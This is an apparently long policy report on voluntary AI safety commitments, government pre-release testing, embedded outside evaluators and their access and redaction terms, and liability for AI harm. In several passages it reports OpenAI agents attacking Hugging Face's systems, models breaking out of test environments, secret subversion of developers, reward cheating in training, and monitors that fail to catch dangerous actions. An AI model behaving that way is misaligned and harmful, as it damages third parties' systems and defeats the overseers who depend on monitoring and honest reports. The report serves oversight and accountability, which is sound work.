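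Under the wording of the Seoul text, Google has a good defence against the charge that the card came too late. Its defence is weaker on outside testers, because it had promised to explain their role and didn't do so when a journalist asked, though the text set no deadline for answering.

Outsiders could easily see that the model card was missing, but the duty to publish was so vague that both sides could claim to be right. Google mainly suffered bad publicity. It published the card a week after Fortune's article, perhaps because of the publicity or perhaps because the card was nearly ready anyway. A deadline would have avoided most of the argument. The commitments could have required companies to publish the report by the day the model became available to anyone outside the company and its testers.

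### Testing agreements with governments

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

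Early access is a specific commitment, because a government tester either receives the model before release or doesn't. But usually only the tester and the developer know whether that happened, so in this case the public learned it from journalists. A government institute that cannot demand a model also has a reason not to complain publicly, because the developer might cooperate less next time.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding that let the US AI Safety Institute, the British institute's counterpart, examine their models directly. Only these two of the 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Cooperation had spread by 2026, when Google gave the US government access to Gemini 4 Carbon for pre-release tests.

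### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a standard procedure for such tests. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together.

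Each developer chooses whether to take part, and the order has no signatories. The 30-day period is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days in advance would still comply. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, which also found no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The procedure would not cover a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. The order also expressly rules out using its section on the procedure to create mandatory licences.

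Agencies finished the details of the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen them shortly before a White House briefing that month, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The document was still confidential in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether one had taken place. However, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

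Some of this secrecy is sensible. Publishing a hacking benchmark could help attackers, and developers could train their models on the questions. But a list of the models the government had examined, and the number of days it had each one, would probably not help attackers. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell which developers take part, so staying away poses little risk to a developer's reputation. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

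The public could still benefit from tests it never hears about. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A bank that fixes its software before criminals can use the same model against it is safer for its customers.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

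- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

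Parts of the accord are specific enough to check, such as whether a company has an independent board committee. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. A company could comply with either a strict or a lenient auditor, so a lot depends on the terms that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic set for their evaluators. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, whose members normally answer to shareholders. People outside the company will learn little from the reports unless the company publishes them.

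A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not name its members or say how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

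The accord shows how quickly companies can update their voluntary commitments. In 2023, companies promised reports on models released to the public, so a company could have kept that promise without telling anyone about an attack by a model it was still testing. The accord covers training and mentions hacking, and the companies signed it eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a pace legislators rarely match. The signatories also accepted that the government might eventually write these measures into law.

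### When promises lapse and who never makes them

System cards, safety frameworks and government tests came into use before any law required them. Without voluntary commitments, lawmakers would have had fewer working examples to copy, and the public would have waited longer for information about dangerous capabilities.

However, promises are least reliable when keeping them requires a large sacrifice. Giving a government early access or finishing a safety report before release can delay a launch, and developers were slower to do either than to describe their models' abilities. In the race example, a careful developer gives up 2 if its rival is also careful. A larger prize for being first would increase that sacrifice, but breaking a promise might be no more embarrassing than before.

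Promises also don't restrain companies that haven't made them. The table shows who signed the three collective promises, including only the first signatories for Seoul.

| Company | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, May 2024 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
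| Mistral, Zhipu | No | Yes | No |
| Apple | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign. The more a promise would require a company to change, the more reason the company has not to sign it. DeepSeek, whose system card for v3.2 didn't mention any safety tests before release, appears on none of the three lists. The White House may never have invited DeepSeek, but that wouldn't help people harmed by a model with open weights.

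A broken promise can have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue companies that deceive consumers. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model before release and then skips the tests, it may face a claim for the false statement even if no law required the tests. OpenAI already faces a deception claim. Such claims make breaking a specific promise more expensive, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep the next promise vague, since it would be very hard to prove in court that a company had failed to "commit generally" to protecting children.

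## Outside evaluators: access, payment and the right to publish

A developer that promises to test its models thoroughly usually also judges whether it kept the promise. An outside evaluator can check if the developer gives it enough access and lets it publish what it finds. The White House accord requires outside evaluation but does not specify the terms, so Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated their own in the autumn of 2026.

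Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a company might want outside evaluation. Anthropic wants to answer publicly for its safety decisions, but some of the evidence behind them could help criminals, and some, such as details of its training and computing power, could help rivals. An outside evaluator can study the secret evidence and publish its conclusions, so people who will never see the test results can at least hear from someone who has and who owns no shares in the company.

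An evaluator can also tell the public that a developer's argument is weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI-driven research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

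Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. METR, which had also read a private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded much more certain than the private one, and only someone who had read both could have noticed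 the difference.

### Five terms that shape a report

How far readers can trust an evaluator's report depends on who selects and pays the evaluator, what it sees, whom it may talk to and who controls publication. A developer that controls any of these terms can bias the report even if no one lies.

Suppose four honest evaluators would estimate the chance that a model could get a dangerous action past its monitors at 2%, 4%, 8% and 10%, an average of 6%. A developer that has read their earlier work can guess who is likely to be lenient and select the one that will report 2%. That evaluator believes its estimate, and readers never learn what the other three would have said.

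Payment can also bias a report, since the evaluator may want another contract. Working for free helps, but the evaluator still needs access, which the developer can withdraw. Suppose the evaluator values its access at 100, and including one critical sentence raises the chance of losing it by two percentage points. The expected loss from including the sentence is then 2, and the evaluator may cut the sentence if it thinks readers would gain less than that. Such cuts all favour the developer, even though each may be easy to defend.

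A developer that chooses which records an evaluator sees can bias the evaluator's report, even if every record is genuine. Suppose a model misbehaved in two of ten training runs and the evaluator may examine three. If the evaluator picks the three at random, it has a 47% chance of missing both bad runs. If the developer picks them and knows which runs were bad, it can make sure the evaluator misses both.

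An evaluator can search a developer's records for answers to the questions it thinks to ask. Employees can also point out questions it has missed, as Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). But a developer that chooses the interviewees can leave out an engineer who objected to a launch. The engineer may also keep quiet, without being told to, if the developer can find out who has spoken to the evaluator. In either case, the evaluator could accurately report that no employee raised a concern with it, even though the engineer had objected.

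Developers usually control publication through a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from the evaluator's report before it is published. Suppose an evaluator finds five pieces of evidence that a monitor works and five that it doesn't. The developer removes four of the unfavourable ones because they would reveal how the monitor is built. Readers then see five pieces of evidence for the monitor and one against it, all of them true. They can partly correct for this if the evaluator is free to tell them that the redactions mostly removed unfavourable evidence.

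### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting in embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Altman promised the same for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

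Six days after the pledge, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described how such access could let evaluators observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. They could then verify whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, which testing a finished model can't show. The company acknowledged that no standards existed yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

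In private negotiations, however, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, one of the two people said, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in talks with some evaluators. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

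Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

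These replies leave much of the story unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto over some reports. OpenAI's distinction between approving a text and redacting it matters for an evaluator's conclusions but much less for the evidence, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

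Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

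Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would not be able to silence its evaluators. This is true of METR's conclusions, but how much of the supporting evidence METR can publish depends on how narrowly Anthropic defines a redaction in practice.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.
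- In the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.
- The third has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Starting an unfamiliar evaluator on a small job is sensible, but SecureBio now has to criticise a company that will soon decide whether to move it up a tier.

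OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. All four will study how well its models behave or how well its safeguards catch misbehaviour, mainly during training and internal use. The agreements came too late to affect GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale the next day.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices; six staff | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
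| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six staff for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after redactions; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can prove it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records and monitoring data from that run | Findings after redactions |
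| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI approves the staff | A report after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers based at OpenAI who analyse the models' internal workings | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |

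Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. It is a good place to look for problems because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can set its own priorities within its one reinforcement learning run. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

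Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses. Evaluators contacted by an employee who is not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

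If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, perhaps from the monitor's logs. This rule protects readers from gossip and OpenAI from a disgruntled employee's mistake, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm testimony against itself. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

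The access falls well short of what Altman promised, although OpenAI called it "deep" and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it can include source code and training data. Von Arx pointed out that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that apparently only two of the four could talk to employees. Mowshowitz noted that none of the projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. He still welcomed the projects as credible, voluntary work.

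OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It said the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, which don't specify a level of access. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to meeting Anthropic's pledge, although the redaction right is hard to reconcile with "without editorial control".

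### Transluce's six weeks

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, shows how the five terms fit together in one agreement. Transluce warned that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

OpenAI selected Transluce and must approve each member of the embedded team, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI pays no fee, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce therefore has no fee at stake, but the two organizations also intend to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027 and have not yet settled its terms. A harsh first report could make those negotiations harder.

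From early December, Transluce's staff will be able to examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They will also see selected alignment tests, many records of past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more during the work, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how any refusals affected its conclusions.

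The right to report refusals addresses a problem from the earlier disclosure example, where customers could not tell a developer with a bad score from one that had never run the test. If Transluce asks for ten sets of results and receives seven, readers will know that OpenAI refused to share three that exist or might exist. They can be suspicious of those three in particular, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse only when it can defend the refusal. But Transluce can't request results from a test it has never heard of, so the right is more useful to an evaluator that can talk freely to staff.

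OpenAI will receive the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control and can disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

That last restriction leaves out some of the most dangerous cases, such as the research model that caused most of the trouble in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that such a model tended to break out of its test environment, it could not publish the result to warn the companies whose systems were at risk. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. Its members can demand repairs, but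 outsiders will not know what they read or whether they acted on it.

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation. A common standard makes agreements easier to compare. If METR and Apollo also used it, readers could judge which of their reports on different developers was better grounded by checking who had approved the staff and what each developer had withheld. The standard does not give evaluators the power to insist on better terms.

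### METR's experience of company review

METR has worked with developers for longer than most evaluators have and has been open about the pressure it felt. For a pilot assessment described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR offered participating companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it avoided obvious comparisons between companies. METR attributed these choices partly to its need for good working relationships, but it stood by its conclusions.

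Evaluators should probably cut a claim that is irrelevant and hard to defend anyway. But an evaluator with nothing to lose might have done more work to make it defensible. The missing comparisons between developers matter too, because a customer choosing between two would want to know which is more careful.

Companies have also directly influenced METR's texts. OpenAI had to approve METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol and requested an edit to METR's review of tests on gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The investigators told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted to Reuters that their choices reflected a fear that developers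 might not invite outsiders in after the next serious incident.

The same investigation shows that an evaluator's findings depend heavily on what the evaluator receives and when. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. After the investigators found gaps in the data, the visit grew to six days over three trips, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. A less persistent team might have stopped after two days and written an honest report based on incomplete records.

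METR's handling of redactions has improved in one respect. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed the redactions, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were good. Readers who can't see the redacted text can therefore learn whether an outsider thought the redactions were justified.

The largest redactions came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed some 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the speed-up. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most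 informative. METR shared its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. This assessment was separate from the embedded programme, so it doesn't show how the "narrow" redactions promised in October will work.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable, and if it is correct, the public shares Anthropic's interest in keeping the details secret. But the same argument would justify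 hiding almost any evidence about how AI speeds up research, and Anthropic also gains from the secrecy. An evaluator could test the argument by stating, for each redaction, whether it agreed that publication would help other developers go faster.

An evaluator needs no permission to test a model if its weights are public. METR assessed models by DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It could publish whatever it liked about the models, but it learned nothing about how the companies had trained them or what the companies' staff had noticed.

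### Leaks, secrets and three dismissals

Developers restrict evaluators for several reasons besides avoiding embarrassment. An evaluator who works at Anthropic in spring and OpenAI in autumn could unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to the other. According to Reuters, proposals for preventing this included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would discourage frank conversations. Barring simultaneous work is easier to justify, but it leaves each evaluator with fewer developers to turn to if one withdraws access.

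Security is a good reason for developers to be cautious about giving outside evaluators access. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by accident. It believes they got no sensitive information in either case, and it has since spent more on security. An evaluator that holds unreleased results from several developers would be a more attractive target than any one developer.

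Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks themselves. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators can also work on the developer's own computers, as Transluce will, so that the data stays there. These precautions protect secrets while still letting evaluators see the evidence, so they are better than withholding it.

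A leak can also come from inside the developer. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. The reported reason, relayed by Mowshowitz, was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

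The researchers said they worried that OpenAI was abandoning its promise on embedded evaluators. Another of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were haggling with the company over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and "nobody had a good answer". When the November terms came out, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

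Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a rule on sharing information, and the rule may have been stricter than Altman's pledge implied. Without knowing what they shared, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, OpenAI employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less, unless the law protects them.

### What six people can check

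Even an evaluator with excellent terms has to choose what to look at. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell replied that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice to build on. Six researchers with employee-level access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up.

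OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra alone covered more than 54,000 coding tasks. Six evaluators who each read 50 records a day would need 180 working days to read them all. If they instead read 300 at random and found no misbehaviour, the model could still have misbehaved in 1% of the tasks, or about 540. A sample of that size would miss misbehaviour that common about 5% of the time. Software that searches the records can help a lot, but it mainly finds what its makers thought to look for.

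John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, was more enthusiastic and called the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight" people had been asking for. He and Krell don't really disagree, because six people can find serious problems in the areas they reach, as the three Hugging Face investigators did, but can't certify the areas they don't reach.

Even with more staff, evaluators would still have to work out what a test result means. OpenAI has pointed out that performance depends on both the model and its "harness", the software around it that gives it tools and memory, and that a useful report specifies which claim the set-up was designed to test. In OpenAI's experiment after the Hugging Face attack, for example, adding ChatGPT's public harness made break-ins far rarer. Two honest evaluators who chose different set-ups could therefore reach opposite conclusions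 about the same model.

METR had a similar difficulty in its November assessment. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's staff disagreed on some points. An evaluator's independence gives readers a reason to believe that it has reported its honest opinion, but doesn't make the evidence clearer.

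### Who should pay, and the pollution auditors of Gujarat

Money for evaluation is no longer scarce. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, although they have given it free use of their models. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Accenture also helps companies and governments adopt AI, so it would lose business if these clients came to think AI was dangerous. Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

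The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The law there required many plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams then repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

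Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but 59% actually did. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

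The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. An agreement that changes only one may therefore achieve less. For example, Transluce charges OpenAI nothing, but OpenAI chose Transluce, approves its staff and will help decide whether it returns. A closer match to the experiment would be a fund that all frontier developers pay into and none controls. The fund would assign evaluators at random from a list of those that had passed a security check, and a second evaluator could repeat a random tenth of the work.

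Some of this would be harder with AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, whereas only a few organisations can assess a frontier model, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Anyone with the right instrument can recheck whether a plant exceeds the soot limit, but no comparable instrument exists for misalignment. The plants also had another reason to clean up, because a regulator would read the reports and could punish the worst offenders.

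Repeated measurements are good at catching false readings, which were the main problem in Gujarat. In AI, an evaluator is more likely to report accurately on the wrong question, because the developer narrowed the scope or excluded the right person. A second evaluator working under the same terms would miss the same thing.

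## Liability for harm

Even when an outside evaluator shows that a model is dangerous, releasing it may cost the developer less than repairing it. Liability can change that by making the developer pay damages to the people its model harms.

In the earlier example, a flaw does $500 million of harm unless the developer spends $20 million on a repair. If lost sales cost the developer only 2% of that harm, it won't repair the flaw, let alone look for it. Now suppose the victims have a 20% chance of winning compensation for the other 98%. The developer's share of the harm rises to

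0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.216, or 21.6%.

This is well above the 8% at which testing becomes worthwhile for the developer, but slightly below the 24% that would be needed if the test delayed the release.

Victims' chance of winning compensation depends on whether they can trace the harm to a developer's model, as well as on the law. If half of them find out that an AI model was involved, half of those can show whose model it was, and four-fifths of those persuade a court, one victim in five gets compensation. Better records of which model did what could therefore raise the share of the harm that developers pay for as effectively as a stricter law.

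### What a stranger has to prove

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to look up its rivals' prices, and the agent breaks into a dental clinic's network and deletes patient records. The clinic, which never bought or used the model, could try to hold the developer liable in several ways, and each requires different proof under American law.

| Form of liability | What the plaintiff must prove | What the developer is likely to dispute |
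|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the clinic reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the loss | Whether a reasonable developer would have found the fault |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is very dangerous even when people do it carefully, and it caused the loss | Whether releasing an AI model is comparable to blasting with explosives |
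| Product liability | The developer sold a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings, and the defect caused the loss | Whether a model is a product, and whether the shop misused it |
| Public nuisance | The developer unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares | Whether the harm affects enough people |

Courts that judge negligence often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court found a lack of care because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse skipping a test by pointing out that its rivals skip it too. This makes negligence law useful when competing developers are all rushing, provided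 the plaintiff can find out which tests the developer skipped.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. A developer that ran every known test would still have to pay if a court decided that its activity was abnormally dangerous.

Product liability is often strict as well, and bystanders can sue under it. But to prove that a design is defective, a plaintiff usually has to show that a safer one was feasible, which can be nearly as hard as proving negligence. Product liability also fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, since most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell.

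Under California law, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, so one clinic's lost records would not qualify. Governments bring most public nuisance cases. They can ask a court to end a danger before everyone at risk has been hurt, which a claim for damages cannot do.

American courts often refuse to make a company pay strangers for purely financial losses, however careless it was. If an AI developer's carelessness forced a clinic to shut, a pharmacy next door would probably get nothing for the business it lost.

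Plaintiffs can sue under several forms of liability at once. The seven counts in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) include strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition. In another case, a stalking victim suing as "Doe" alleges that ChatGPT fed the stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. Doe claims negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI also faces more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, Hindustan Times reports.

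In cases like these, a developer can argue that the violent person caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues think AI developers should have a responsibility similar to that of a nuclear plant's operator, who remains liable for harm that other people cause if the operator failed to secure the plant. The comparison is strongest when someone steals a model's weights, and weaker when one customer in a million uses a general-purpose tool to hurt somebody.

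### When the harm is larger than the company

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed companies that are "judgment-proof", meaning that they couldn't pay the full damages a court might award. They take too little care, because they ignore any harm beyond what they can pay.

Suppose a frontier developer is worth $1 trillion, and its next project has a 0.1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a $2 billion precaution that removed the danger would save society $3 billion on average. But the developer can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It will refuse to spend $2 billion on the precaution, even if a court is certain to hold it liable.

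If the developer has only a 20% chance of being held liable, its expected loss falls to $200 million, or 4% of the expected harm, and it would reject any precaution that cost more than that.

The problem is worse for small developers. One worth $10 billion would have an expected loss of $2 million from the same project, so it would reject even a $3 million precaution. Victims would also collect less than the company's valuation, because much of that value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and after a catastrophe there may not be any. The owners would still lose everything, so the threat would deter them, but little would be left to compensate victims.

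### Proposed repairs

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed treating the development of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, with strict liability for the harm it causes. He argues that negligence is too narrow. A court can ask whether a developer should have added a filter, but is unlikely to ask whether it should have trained the model at all. A court also cannot require a safety technique that nobody has invented. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to consider whether to train a model and whether to work on new safety techniques.

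One objection to full liability is that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. If a model helps researchers find a cure, most of the gain goes to patients. A developer that pays for every harm but earns only part of the benefit may hold back a model that society would want.

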